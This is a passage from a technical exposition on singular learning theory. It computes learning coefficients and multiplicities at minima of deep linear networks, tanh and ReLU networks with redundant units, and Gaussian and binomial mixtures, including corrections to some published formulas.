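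The components are easiest to describe when all layers have the same width d. At a typical point of a component, r strands run through the whole network. Each of the other d − r strands from the input breaks once, and a new strand starts in the next layer and runs to the output. The new strand cannot break, because mending that break would give a higher pattern with the same r. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi use this argument for the largest components, but it works for all of them.

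Let e_i be the number of breaks at A_i, so that e₁ + … + e_L = d − r. Every way of choosing these numbers gives one component. The partial product from layer i to layer j has rank d − (e_(i+1) + … + e_j), and counting pairs of strands gives

codimension = r(2d − r) + ½[(d − r)² + e₁² + … + e_L²].

The largest components are those that spread the breaks over the matrices as evenly as possible.

### The lowest coefficient

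Miki Aoyagi derived the lowest λ and its multiplicity for any widths in 2024, and *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* restates the result. Subtract r from every width and sort the results as q₀ ≤ q₁ ≤ … ≤ q_L. Let ℓ be the largest index, from 1 to L, for which q₀ + … + q_ℓ ≥ ℓq_ℓ, and let S be the sum q₀ + … + q_ℓ. Round S/ℓ up to a whole number M, and put a = S − (M − 1)ℓ. Then

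λ = ½r(d₀ + d_L − r) + ¼[(S² + a(ℓ − a))/ℓ − (q₀² + … + q_ℓ²)], and m = a(ℓ − a) + 1.

The first term is the contribution from representing the true function. The rest depends only on the ℓ + 1 narrowest layers, so widening any other layer does not change it.

The product loss has q₀ = q₁ = q₂ = 1. This gives ℓ = 2, S = 3, M = 2 and a = 1, so λ = ¼[(9 + 1)/2 − 3] = 1/2 and m = 2, as before.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi showed that this complicated expression for λ is half the codimension of the zero-loss set, by calculating the codimension independently and comparing the two formulas. However, their formula for the multiplicity is a(ℓ − a), without the final + 1. It gives 1 for the product loss instead of 2, and it gives 0 whenever ℓ divides S, as with two layers of width 2 and a zero true function, where a = ℓ = 2. The multiplicity m is the order of a pole, so it cannot be 0. Aoyagi's formula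 gives the correct value, 1, in these cases.

When the true function is zero, λ and m do not depend on the order of the widths. For example, a network with widths 2, 2 and 3 has 10 weights and three components of minima, while one with widths 2, 3 and 2 has 12 weights and two components. In both networks the smallest codimension is 4 and two components have it, so λ = 2 and m = 2. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi found this surprising, and their proof relies on topology because the patterns of the two networks do not match up one to one. If r is positive, the order matters because the first term depends on d₀ and d_L.

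*The main reasons for matrices multiplying to zero* (Koncki and Rimányi, 2025) describes the largest components for widths in any order. With widths 2, 3, 2 and 3, for example, there are three, each of codimension 4. One consists of the minima where A₃ and A₂A₁ both have rank at most 1.

### How depth changes the pair

With equal widths and a zero true function, the network has d breaks to distribute. If L is at least d, each break can go in a different matrix. The smallest codimension is then d(d + 1)/2, so λ = d(d + 1)/4 and m = d(L − d) + 1. For width 2, this gives the following values.

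| Layers L | Lowest λ | m | Largest components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3/2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3/2 | 5 | 6 |

*Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* describes λ as decreasing when layers are added. At a fixed width, though, λ stops decreasing at L = d, and further layers only raise m.

In a two-layer network, m at a minimum is the number of components of smallest codimension that pass through that minimum. The last row of the table also shows that this rule does not extend to deeper networks. With four layers of width 2, six such components pass through the origin, but m is 5. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi knew of no simple relation between the two numbers. With the missing 1 restored, the highest m equals the total number of components of smallest codimension for every network with at most three layers.

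The pattern in which every off-diagonal entry equals r is below every other pattern with the same corner entry. Minima with each of the other patterns therefore occur arbitrarily close to minima with this one, and by semicontinuity none of them is more degenerate. Rohan Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland use minima with this pattern as their most degenerate test points in *From Global to Local*. They add that the multiplicity m of these minima is greater than one, but this is not always true. For equal widths, m is 1 whenever L divides d − r, as with two layers of width 2 and a true function of zero.

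### The coefficient at any minimum

Hitchcock and Hoogland also give a procedure for finding λ at an arbitrary minimum of a network with equal widths:

1. Write down the rank pattern R of the minimum.
2. Find every maximal pattern S with R ≤ S and corner entry r.
3. Calculate the codimension of each corresponding component from its strands.
4. Take half the smallest codimension.

Without the restriction on the corner entry, the only maximal pattern would be that of a network whose matrices are all invertible. Their theorem omits this restriction, but their algorithm includes it. The algorithm finds the maximal patterns one at a time. It maximises the sum of the entries, then adds the condition that the next pattern must exceed the previous one in at least one entry, and repeats until no pattern is left.

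The number of maximal patterns makes this slow, and Hitchcock and Hoogland used it only for networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. Their largest networks of this kind had five layers of width 50. If r = 1, the zero-loss set of such a network has 292,825 components.

The numbers of breaks offer a shorter route. A minimum with ranks r_ij lies on the component with breaks e₁, …, e_L exactly when

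e_(i+1) + … + e_j ≤ d − r_ij for all i < j.

The number of breaks in any stretch of the network is at most the rank that its partial product has lost. We can then minimise e₁² + … + e_L² under these conditions by solving for only L whole numbers, without listing the components.

### Three layers of width 2

In the example with three 2×2 matrices, d = 2 and r = 0, so there are two breaks to place and six components.

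| Breaks (e₁, e₂, e₃) | r₀₁, r₁₂, r₂₃ | r₀₂, r₁₃ | Codimension | Passes through the example? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 2 | 4 | no |
| (0, 2, 0) | 2, 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 4 | no |
| (0, 0, 2) | 2, 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 4 | no |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1, 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 3 | no |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 3 | yes |
| (0, 1, 1) | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 3 | yes |

In the example, A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₂A₁ all have rank 1, and A₃A₂ is zero. The component with breaks (1, 1, 0) does not contain the example, because A₂A₁ is zero everywhere on that component. The other two components of codimension 3 do contain it, so λ = 3/2.

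A direct calculation gives the same answer. For nearby parameters, we can choose bases in which A₁ is diagonal with entries 1 and p, and A₂ is diagonal with entries 1 and q, where p and q are small. Let s and v be the two columns of A₃ in these bases. The product A₃A₂A₁ then has the columns s and pqv. Since v stays away from zero, K is comparable to

s₁² + s₂² + p²q².

By the sum rule, λ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/2 and m = 2. The component with breaks (1, 0, 1) is given by s = 0 and p = 0, and the component with breaks (0, 1, 1) by s = 0 and q = 0. They cross at the example as the two axes do in the product loss.

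All six components meet at the origin, where all three matrices are zero. There, λ is still 3/2, but m is 3. If A₂ is instead the identity matrix, with A₁ and A₃ as in the example, only the component with breaks (1, 0, 1) passes through the point, and (λ, m) is (3/2, 1).

The coefficient is higher only where two of the matrices are invertible and the third is zero. Near such a minimum, K is comparable to the sum of the four squared entries of the third matrix, so λ = 2. At any other minimum, at least two of the matrices are singular, so it lies on a component of codimension 3.

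### Is the local rule a theorem?

The procedure assumes that λ is half the local codimension at every minimum. In 2024, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi proved this for the lowest λ and wrote that they expected it to hold locally too and planned to return to the question. *From Global to Local* states the local rule as a theorem without proof, crediting it to the 2024 result about the lowest λ. There appears to be no published proof that covers every minimum.

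Much of the rule follows from known results. Half the codimension is always an upper bound on λ. On a largest component, this bound equals the lowest λ of the whole network, so the rule holds at every point of such a component, including where it crosses others. If the widths are equal and all but two of the matrices are invertible, we can absorb the invertible ones into the other two and use the two-layer formula.

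The rule also holds at a typical point of every smaller component, because such a point is Morse–Bott. To first order, a small change of weights can connect a strand from the input to a strand that reaches the output if the second strand starts at most one layer after the first ends. The rank of the Jacobian is the number of such pairs, including pairs that involve a strand running through the whole network. At a maximal pattern, no other pairs contribute to the codimension, since joining any other pair would give a higher pattern with the same r, so the rank equals the codimension.

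The remaining case is minima in networks with at least three layers where smaller components cross and none of the largest components pass through. There, the procedure is guaranteed only to give an upper bound on λ. Sampler tests that treat its output as exact rely on the unproved part of the rule if they include such minima. Tests at the most degenerate minima avoid this problem because Aoyagi's formula covers them.

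### Mildly singular

The lowest λ of a deep linear network equals half the codimension, the general upper bound. This is what Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi mean by "mildly singular". The cusp y² = x³ has codimension 1 but λ = 5/12, below the bound of 1/2.

In nonlinear networks, λ can fall much further below the bound, because a nonlinear activation can raise a weight to a higher power in the output than the first power it has in a linear network. In the linear chain of L layers with one unit each and a zero true function, λ is 1/2 at every minimum. If every hidden unit squares its input, a three-layer chain outputs w₃w₂²w₁⁴x⁴. With L layers, w₁ appears to the power 2^(L−1), so λ = 1/2^L wherever w₁ = 0.

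The two chains have the same zero-loss set, the union of the L coordinate hyperplanes, which has codimension 1. With ten layers, the lowest λ is 1/2 in the linear chain and 1/1024 in the other. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore warn against assuming that results from deep linear networks carry over to other models.

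## What do dead, duplicated and zero-output hidden units do to the coefficient?

A hidden unit is redundant if the network can compute the true function without it. In the smallest tanh network with a redundant unit, λ is lower when that unit duplicates the needed one than when its output weight is zero, although the network computes the same function in both cases. With many redundant tanh units, this order can reverse. A ReLU unit that never activates adds nothing to λ.

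### The minima of a two-unit network

Consider a network with one input, one output and no biases, which computes

a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x).

Let the true function be tanh x, which needs only one unit. *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds* (Amari, Park and Ozeki, 2006) describes three ways a tanh unit can be redundant. Its output weight can be zero, its incoming weights can be zero, or its incoming weights can be equal or opposite to those of another unit. The paper cites proofs from the 1990s that these are the only ways in networks without biases.

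Apart from swapping the units and reversing both signs in a unit, which changes nothing because tanh is odd, the minima form three lines:

- a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0, with b₂ free (zero output weight)
- a₁ = b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, with a₂ free (zero incoming weight)
- b₁ = b₂ = 1 and a₁ + a₂ = 1 (duplicate units)

Each line has codimension 3 in the four-dimensional parameter space.

Near the first two lines, a₁ = 1 + s and b₁ = 1 + t, with s and t small. To first order, the needed unit's error is s·tanh x + t·x·tanh′(x), and the redundant unit adds a₂ tanh(b₂x). If b₂ is not close to 0, 1 or −1, the functions tanh x, x·tanh′(x) and tanh(b₂x) are linearly independent, so the three terms cannot cancel. K is then comparable to s² + t² + a₂², which gives λ = 3/2 and m = 1.

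If b₂ is close to zero instead, the redundant unit adds about a₂b₂x, and K is comparable to s² + t² + a₂²b₂². Where a₂ is nonzero, this is again a sum of three squares. Where both weights are zero, the last term is the product loss, so λ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/2 and m = 2.

### Why a duplicate has a lower coefficient

Near the line of duplicates, write b₁ = 1 + u₁ and b₂ = 1 + u₂. Expanding both units around tanh x gives the error

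(a₁ + a₂ − 1)·tanh x + (a₁u₁ + a₂u₂)·x·tanh′(x) + ½(a₁u₁² + a₂u₂²)·x²·tanh″(x) + …

Call the first two coefficients s and t, and let δ = u₂ − u₁. When s and t are zero, a₁u₁² + a₂u₂² equals a₁a₂δ², and all later coefficients are multiples of it. K is therefore comparable to

s² + t² + a₁²a₂²δ⁴.

If both output weights are nonzero, this gives λ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 5/4 and m = 1. If a₂ = 0, the last term becomes a₂²δ⁴ up to a constant factor. This again has the form x²y⁴, with coefficient 1/4 and multiplicity 1, so the total is still 5/4.

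The fourth power appears because the incoming weights of two duplicate units can move apart without changing the output to first order. For example, with a₁ = a₂ = 1/2 and incoming weights 1 + h and 1 − h, the output changes by only about ½h²x²·tanh″(x), so K is of order h⁴. Raising a zero output weight to h makes K of order h².

| Redundant unit | K is comparable to | Hessian rank | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
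| Zero output weight, with b₂ not 0, 1 or −1 | s² + t² + a₂² | 3 | 3/2 | 1 |
| Zero incoming weight, nonzero output weight | s² + t² + b₂² | 3 | 3/2 | 1 |
| Both weights zero | s² + t² + a₂²b₂² | 2 | 3/2 | 2 |
| Duplicate, both output weights nonzero | s² + t² + δ⁴ | 2 | 5/4 | 1 |
| Duplicate, one output weight zero | s² + t² + a₂²δ⁴ | 2 | 5/4 | 1 |

The first line and the line of duplicates have the same dimension and compute the same function, but the coefficient is 3/2 on the first and 5/4 on the second. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the nearly optimal region around a duplicate is 100 times as large as the one around a typical zero-output minimum, up to a constant factor.

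A continuous path of minima also connects the two kinds. One such path starts at a₂ = 0 and b₂ = 3, where λ = 3/2, and b₂ then decreases to 1. When b₂ reaches 1, the second unit becomes a duplicate of the first and λ drops to 5/4. λ stays at 5/4 as output weight moves from the first unit to the second, until a₁ = 0. Moving b₁ away from 1 then raises λ to 3/2 again. The network computes tanh x along the whole path, using only the first unit at the start and only the second at the end.

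The earlier lower bound on λ, half the Hessian rank, does not separate all of these cases. In the table, the rank is 2 both at duplicates and where both weights are zero, but 2λ is 5/2 at duplicates and 3 where both weights are zero. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proves that the bound also holds at local minima that are not global.

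Researchers noticed the statistical effects of redundant units before anyone could calculate λ. Amari and colleagues recount that in 1993 Hagiwara, Toda and Usui found the Akaike information criterion, which penalises every parameter equally, to be bad at choosing the size of such networks, and traced the failure to the networks' singular structure. Amari and colleagues also argue that a smooth prior on the weights favours functions that a smaller network can compute, because infinitely many parameter settings produce each of these functions. Each of the three lines is a one-dimensional family of parameters, so this argument applies equally to all three, and distinguishing them requires λ.

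### Adding up groups of units

*Learning Coefficient of Vandermonde Matrix-Type Singularities in Model Selection* (Aoyagi, 2019) gives a rule for splitting λ into parts at any minimum of a network with one layer of tanh units. Units with the same incoming weights, ignoring an overall sign, form a group, and units with zero incoming weights form a group of their own. Each group contributes separately to λ, and the contributions add up because different groups produce linearly independent functions.

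With one input and one output, a needed unit on its own contributes 1 to the local learning coefficient, and a needed unit and its one duplicate together contribute 5/4. A redundant unit on its own contributes 1/2, whether its output weight or its incoming weight is zero.

A single duplicate lowers λ only if the unit it copies is needed. Suppose two redundant units share a nonzero incoming weight that no needed unit has, and their output weights cancel. If their incoming weights move apart by δ, the output changes to first order in δ, by a multiple of a₂δ. The pair adds 1 to λ, the same as two redundant units with zero output weights and different incoming weights. In larger groups, sharing such a weight does lower λ. Three redundant units with zero output weights add 5/4 if they share one and 3/2 if their incoming weights differ.

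Aoyagi also has an exact formula for a group of q redundant tanh units whose weights are all zero, again with one input and one output. If k is the largest whole number with k² ≤ q, the group contributes

(q + k² + k) / (2(2k + 1)),

with multiplicity 2 if q is a perfect square and 1 otherwise. For q = 1 this gives 1/2 and 2, as in the table. The contribution grows only like half the square root of q, so 100 redundant units with 200 weights add just 5 to λ.

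### A budget rule

For other activations and larger networks, Kurumadani proves an upper bound on λ at minima where the redundant units have zero weights, and at some minima with duplicate units. Kurumadani holds the needed units fixed and expands the network's error in the weights of the redundant units. Each term is a function of the data times a coefficient that depends on the weights, and K is small only if all these coefficients are small.

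Kurumadani reads the bound as a shopping problem. Each coefficient is an item, and its price is its lowest degree in the redundant incoming weights (measured from the needed unit's weight, in the case of duplicates). The budget β is the number of redundant incoming weights, and the shopper wants at most α items, where α is the number of redundant output weights. The shopper buys the cheapest items first and may buy a fraction of the last one. If r is the rank of the Hessian,

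λ ≤ r/2 + ½ × (number of items bought).

The bound comes from a trade-off between the incoming and output weights. Suppose the redundant incoming weights all have size h, so that they occupy a volume of about h^β. A coefficient with price p is h^p times a combination of output weights, and it must stay below √ε. If h^p is already below √ε, any output weights will do. Otherwise, the combination must be smaller than √ε/h^p. Choosing h to maximise the total volume gives the bound. This maximisation is a linear programme in the exponent of h, and the shopping problem is its dual.

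Kurumadani's worked example has four tanh units with one input and one output, and the true function is again tanh x. The three redundant units have zero weights. Since tanh contains only odd powers, the coefficients are

a₂b₂ʲ + a₃b₃ʲ + a₄b₄ʲ for j = 1, 3, 5, …

The item sizes are therefore 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the capacity is 3, which fits the first item and two thirds of the second, or 5/3 items in total. With r = 2, the bound is λ ≤ 1 + ½·(5/3) = 11/6, whereas half the number of parameters is 4. The best size for the incoming weights is h = ε^(1/6). They then occupy a volume of about ε^(1/2), the first coefficient restricts the output weights by a factor of ε^(1/3), and the other coefficients are already small enough. The combined volume is about ε^(5/6), which contributes 5/6 to the bound, and the needed unit contributes the remaining 1.

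### When the bound is exact

The proof requires the coefficients to be independent functions of the output weights for at least one choice of the redundant incoming weights. If they are independent for every nonzero choice, the bound is exact. The multiplicity is then 2 if the shopper's budget runs out exactly when they have bought every item at some price, and 1 otherwise.

One redundant unit in a network with one input and one output satisfies this condition, so the rule applies and reproduces the two-unit table. Where both weights are zero, the budget of 1 covers exactly one item of size 1, which adds 1/2 to the coefficient and gives m = 2. For a duplicate, the smallest item has size 2, so the budget covers half of it, which adds 1/4 and gives m = 1.

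In the example with three redundant units, independence fails when two of the incoming weights are equal or opposite, or when one is zero. In these cases Kurumadani's argument proves only an inequality, but Aoyagi's formula gives the same 5/6 for q = 3, so the true value is 11/6.

In other networks the bound is too high. For reduced-rank regression with 2×2 matrices and a zero true function, the bound gives 2 at the origin instead of 3/2. The network function's coefficients are the entries of A₂A₁, which are independent functions of A₂ only if A₁ is invertible.

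The same thing happens with tanh. Suppose a network has two inputs, two outputs and two redundant units with zero weights. The redundant units have four outgoing weights, and they output nothing when these are zero, so they contribute at most 4/2 = 2 to the coefficient. Aoyagi's exact value is 5/3. This is higher than the linear value of 3/2 because the cubic terms of tanh prevent some of the cancellation possible in a linear network.

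### Zeroed or duplicated units?

With one input and one output, raising λ by successive steps of 1/2 takes 2, 3, 4 and so on additional duplicates of a needed tanh unit, because the first-order coefficient can cancel. With zero-weight units, the same steps take 1, 3, 5 and so on. Duplicates therefore add less to λ at first, but the number needed per step grows more slowly, so they eventually add more. The table shows how much q redundant units add to λ. In both columns, all of these units have zero output weights.

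| Redundant units q | Zero incoming weights | Duplicates of one needed unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 5 | 11/10 | 1 |
| 8 | 7/5 | 11/8 |
| 9 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| 10 | 11/7 | at most 8/5 |
| 16 | 2 | at most 13/6 |

Duplicates have a lower λ than zeroed minima for up to eight redundant units, and the two tie at nine. The values for duplicates come from Kurumadani's bound, but they are exact up to nine units because the smaller value in each row matches the learning coefficient Aoyagi derived earlier for the whole model. From ten units on, the zeroed minima attain that coefficient, so duplicates cannot have a lower λ.

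Arrangements that mix zeroed and duplicate units are less degenerate. With two redundant units, zeroing one and making the other a duplicate adds 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 to the coefficient, more than zeroing both (2/3) or making both duplicates (1/2).

With two duplicates of a needed unit, the multiplicity begins to depend on the signs of the output weights. Suppose all three output weights are nonzero and add up to 1. Once the first two coefficients are zero, the remaining error is a quadratic form in the two differences between incoming weights. If exactly one output weight is negative, the form factors as uv, so K contains u²v² and m = 2. Otherwise the form vanishes only when both differences are zero, so K contains u⁴ + v⁴ and m = 1. In both cases λ = 3/2.

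The number of redundant units at which zeroed units overtake duplicates depends on the activation function. The expansion of swish, x/(1 + e^(−x)), around zero has terms of order 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on. After the first term, these orders are lower than those for tanh, and zeroed units tie with duplicates at 17 redundant units. For e^x − 1, which has terms of every order, Kurumadani's bound for duplicates never exceeds the one for zeroed units.

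More outputs reduce the advantage of duplicates. If the network has d₂ outputs, a duplicate's output weights can point in a different direction from those of the needed unit, and the first-order changes then no longer cancel. This leaves d₂ − 1 first-order terms. Under the budget rule, duplicates in a tanh network with two or more outputs have a strict advantage only if the number of redundant units is between d₂ and d₂ + 2. With one redundant unit and two outputs, both arrangements add 1/2 to the coefficient.

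### ReLU units and the loss of analyticity

A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so it can be redundant over a whole region of parameter space. Suppose the data x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a redundant unit outputs a·max(0, x − c), where c is the position of its kink. Its average squared output is

a²(1 − c)³/3 for c between 0 and 1, and 0 for c ≥ 1.

If c is above 1, the unit is dead. It is inactive on all the data and stays inactive under small changes to a and c, so it adds nothing to λ. If c is below 1 and a = 0, the unit is live and K grows like a², which adds 1/2 to λ unless the unit's kink coincides with that of a needed unit.

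At the edge, c = 1, the unit is dead in half of any small ball around the minimum. The volume of that half doesn't shrink with ε, so the unit again adds nothing to the coefficient. On the live side alone, a²(1 − c)³ would have coefficient 1/3, but this part of the volume becomes negligible as ε → 0. The coefficient at the edge is therefore the lower of the two neighbouring values, as semicontinuity requires.

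No analytic function behaves like this, because an analytic function on a connected domain is zero everywhere if it is zero on an open region. The theorems about poles and rational exponents, and Muta and Imaizumi's bound on the rank, therefore do not apply directly. The volume law still makes sense, and we can calculate λ from it.

ReLU differs most from tanh where all of a redundant unit's weights are zero. For a ReLU unit with output a·max(0, bx + c), where c is now a bias, three eighths of the directions around b = c = 0 lead to a dead unit on this data. The ReLU unit therefore adds nothing to λ, whereas the corresponding tanh unit adds 1/2 and raises the multiplicity.

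Suppose a ReLU unit duplicates a needed one, with the same kink inside the data and facing the same way. If the kinks move apart by δ while the first-order changes cancel, the output is wrong only between them. The error there has height and width of order δ, so K is of order |δ|³ instead of the δ⁴ found for tanh, and the duplicate adds 1/3 to the coefficient.

| Redundant ReLU unit | Total λ with one needed unit |
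|---|---|
| Dead, or at the edge of the dead region | 1 |
| Duplicate, kink inside the data | 4/3 |
| Live with zero output weight and its own kink | 3/2 |

The needed unit contributes 1 in every row. It has three parameters, but rescaling its weights leaves only two directions that change the function.

### General results for ReLU networks

*Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* derives λ for a ReLU network with one hidden layer by reducing it to linear networks. It first removes every unit that stays inactive on all the data when the parameters change slightly. It then divides the input space into regions where the same units are active, so the network is linear in each region. λ is then a sum of reduced-rank regression values, one for each group of hidden units, with the bias counted as an extra input. The multiplicities combine as in the sum rule.

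This agrees with the values for a needed unit, a dead unit and a live unit with zero output weight. However, the reduction treats the regions as fixed, and their boundaries move when the weights change. If two duplicates count as one group, the formula gives λ = 1, which is correct when both units are active on all the data, because the network is linear on that data. When the kink lies inside the data, the formula leaves out the strip between the two units' kinks, and the correct value is 4/3.

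For deep networks, *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2023) proves an upper bound without assuming analyticity, by directly estimating the volume of a chosen set of nearly optimal parameters. If the inputs are bounded or never negative, the lowest λ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that generates the data, however many extra units and layers the model has.

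The proof makes redundant units dead. From the second hidden layer on, every unit receives only nonnegative inputs, so a unit with negative weights and a negative bias never activates, and its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the network's output. In the first hidden layer, a sufficiently negative bias does the same if the inputs are bounded. Redundant layers are harmless because, with suitable positive weights and biases, their units stay active and pass on a linear function of their input, which the output layer can undo.

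If the inputs are unbounded and take both signs, large inputs can activate a redundant unit in the first hidden layer. The unit's outgoing weights then have to be small, and the bound rises by 1/2 for each weight that leads to a needed unit in the next layer.

Nagayasu and Watanabe do not use the rescaling symmetry, so their bound for bounded inputs is higher than necessary. Each needed hidden unit can be rescaled along one direction without changing K, so each lowers the bound by 1/2. For a true network with one input, one hidden unit, one output and two biases, the bound falls from 2 to 3/2.

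## How does the coefficient vary among the ways a mixture can fit too few components?

A mixture model treats each observation as a draw from one of several distributions, called components, each with its own weight. If the data come from fewer components than the model has, the extra ones can either coincide with a needed one or have zero weight. Under a flat prior, the local learning coefficient λ is lower where the extra components coincide with needed ones, but a prior that favours small weights can reverse this order.

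### Two Gaussians fitted to one

Take the model with density (1 − a)·N(μ₁, 1) + a·N(μ₂, 1), where N(μ, 1) is the normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The two means and the weight a are unknown. If the true distribution is N(0, 1), the minima form two kinds of line:

- merged: μ₁ = μ₂ = 0, with a free
- emptied: a = 0 and μ₁ = 0, with μ₂ free (or the same with the two Gaussians swapped)

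To expand K, divide the density of N(μ, 1) by that of N(0, 1). The ratio is

e^(μx − μ²/2) = 1 + μx + ½μ²(x² − 1) + …

The functions of x that multiply different powers of μ are uncorrelated under the true distribution. For bounded means, K is therefore comparable to a weighted sum of the squares of M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, where M_k = (1 − a)μ₁^k + aμ₂^k. Because the weights cannot be negative, every later M_k is at most a constant multiple of M₂, so only M₁ and M₂ matter. Let s = M₁ be the overall mean and δ = μ₂ − μ₁ the gap between the Gaussians. Then M₂ = s² + a(1 − a)δ², and K is comparable to

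s² + a²(1 − a)²δ⁴.

| Minima | K is comparable to | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged, with a strictly between 0 and 1 | s² + δ⁴ | 3/4 | 1 |
| Emptied, with the unused mean away from 0 | s² + a² | 1 | 1 |
| Where the two lines meet | s² + a²δ⁴ | 3/4 | 1 |

If two merged Gaussians move apart by a distance of order δ while their overall mean stays at zero, the density changes only by order δ², because the main effect is a slight increase in variance. Giving weight a to a Gaussian somewhere else changes the density by order a. The emptied line, where a = 0, is on the edge of the parameter space because a cannot be negative, but this does not change λ, as in Jin's worker model. The two-unit tanh network had the same gap of 1/4 in λ between a duplicate unit and a typical unit with zero output weight.

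Mathias Drton and Martyn Plummer simulated this mixture in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, with a uniform prior on the weight and normal priors on the means. They drew 200 datasets at each of several sample sizes from 50 to 100, and measured the slope of twice the log marginal likelihood, relative to the log-likelihood of the truth, against log N. This slope should approach −2λ for the lowest λ. It was −1.62 for standard normal data, where the predicted slope was −1.5, and −2.98 for data from a mixture with means −2 and 2, where the predicted slope was −3.

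Both predictions use lowest values that Miki Aoyagi derived in 2010. These are λ = 3/4 for a single Gaussian and λ = 3/2 for a real mixture of two, both with m = 1. For the mixture of two, the only minima are a regular point and its copy with the labels swapped, so the local value at both is also 3/2.

### Two binomials fitted to one

The binomial mixture that Kurumadani analyses has the same geometry as the Gaussian mixture. Each observation is the number of successes in two trials. In the model, the success probability is ½ + θ₁ with weight ½ − τ and ½ + θ₂ with weight ½ + τ. The true success probability is ½. If M₁ and M₂ are now the weighted averages of θ and θ², the model's probabilities of zero, one and two successes are ¼ − M₁ + M₂, ½ − 2M₂ and ¼ + M₁ + M₂. To leading order K is 4M₁² + 8M₂², so the merged and emptied minima have the same coefficients as they do in the Gaussian mixture.

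Near the merged line, Kurumadani replaces θ₁ with x = θ₁ + θ₂(1 + 2τ)/(1 − 2τ), which is proportional to the overall mean shift. Writing y for θ₂, the leading part of K is

(1 − 2τ)²x² + 8y⁴(1 + 2τ)²/(1 − 2τ)².

For τ near zero, this is comparable to x² + y⁴, so λ = 3/4 as before. Kurumadani confirms this value with two blow-ups. The first is centered on the whole line x = y = 0, since blowing up only the origin would leave the other minima near it unresolved.

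1. Where |y| ≤ |x|, put y = xt. Then K becomes x²(1 + x²t⁴) with the weight |x|, which gives the candidate (1 + 1)/2 = 1.
2. Where |x| ≤ |y|, put x = yt. Then K becomes y²(t² + y²) with the weight |y|. If t is not zero, the candidate is again 1. At t = y = 0 the bracket vanishes, so this place needs a second blow-up.
3. For |y| ≤ |t|, put y = tu. Then K becomes t⁴u²(1 + u²) with the weight t²|u|. The candidates are (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4 from t and 1 from u.
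4. For |t| ≤ |y|, put t = yv. Then K becomes y⁴(1 + v²) with the weight y², and the candidate is 3/4.

The lowest candidate for λ is 3/4, and only one coordinate attains it at each place, so m = 1. If the first blow-up were enough, λ would be 1, half the codimension. The second blow-up is necessary because K has no y² term, so the points on the line of minima are not Morse–Bott, even though the line is smooth.

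Fixing both weights at ½ makes the merged minimum an isolated point. For that model, Kurumadani finds K = θ₁² + 8θ₂⁴ + … in slightly different coordinates, and again λ = 3/4. Letting the weight vary therefore adds a parameter and a line of minima but doesn't change λ.

The number of trials matters more when the truth is a real mixture. Two trials determine only M₁ and M₂, so the three parameters are not identifiable and λ = 1. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* notes that a mixture of H binomials needs at least 2H − 1 trials for its minima to be isolated points that differ only by relabelling. With three or more trials, λ rises to 3/2 when the truth is a real mixture of two binomials, but the merged value stays at 3/4 when the truth is a single binomial.

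### More than two mixture components

The same calculation works for H Gaussians with known variance when the true distribution mixes H₀ of them. The needed Gaussians have H₀ means and H₀ − 1 free weights, which contribute (2H₀ − 1)/2 to λ. Each extra Gaussian adds 1/4 if it has the same mean as a needed one, whether or not its weight is zero, and 1/2 if it has zero weight and a mean of its own.

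| Gaussians in the model, H | True number, H₀ | λ with all extras merged (lowest) | λ with all extras emptied | Half the number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3/2 | 5/2 |
| 3 | 2 | 7/4 | 2 | 5/2 |
| 4 | 1 | 5/4 | 2 | 7/2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 5/2 | 7/2 |
| 4 | 3 | 11/4 | 3 | 7/2 |

The lowest λ is (3H₀ + H − 2)/4. For binomial mixtures, Kurumadani uses the local value at a smooth point to derive the same expression as an upper bound on the lowest λ. The bound is exact for Gaussians because the weights cannot be negative. In a tanh network, output weights of opposite sign can cancel, so three duplicates of one unit add 2/3 to λ. Three extra Gaussians merged with a needed one add 3/4, because their contributions to the variance are all positive and cannot cancel.

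### How the prior changes the order

A smooth positive prior does not affect λ, but many common priors on mixture weights are zero or infinite at a = 0. We include such a prior by multiplying the volume element by the prior's density. Lin and Graziani both define their thresholds with this factor, which enters the monomial rule in the same way as the weight from a blow-up.

A standard choice is the Beta(α, α) prior, whose density is proportional to a^(α−1)(1 − a)^(α−1). It is flat for α = 1, vanishes at a = 0 for α > 1 and diverges there for α < 1. On the emptied line, K is comparable to s² + a² and the prior supplies the weight a^(α−1). The monomial rule gives α/2 for the second term, so

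λ = ½ + α/2 = (1 + α)/2.

We can also see this by using b = a^α as the coordinate, which makes the prior flat near zero and turns a² into b^(2/α). For α = 1/2 this is b⁴, so emptying is as degenerate as merging, and for smaller α emptying is more degenerate.

On the merged line, with a strictly between 0 and 1, the prior is smooth and positive, so λ stays at 3/4. Where the lines meet, the term a²δ⁴ gives two candidates, α/2 and 1/4.

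| α | λ merged | λ emptied | λ where the lines meet | m where they meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3/4 | 3/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
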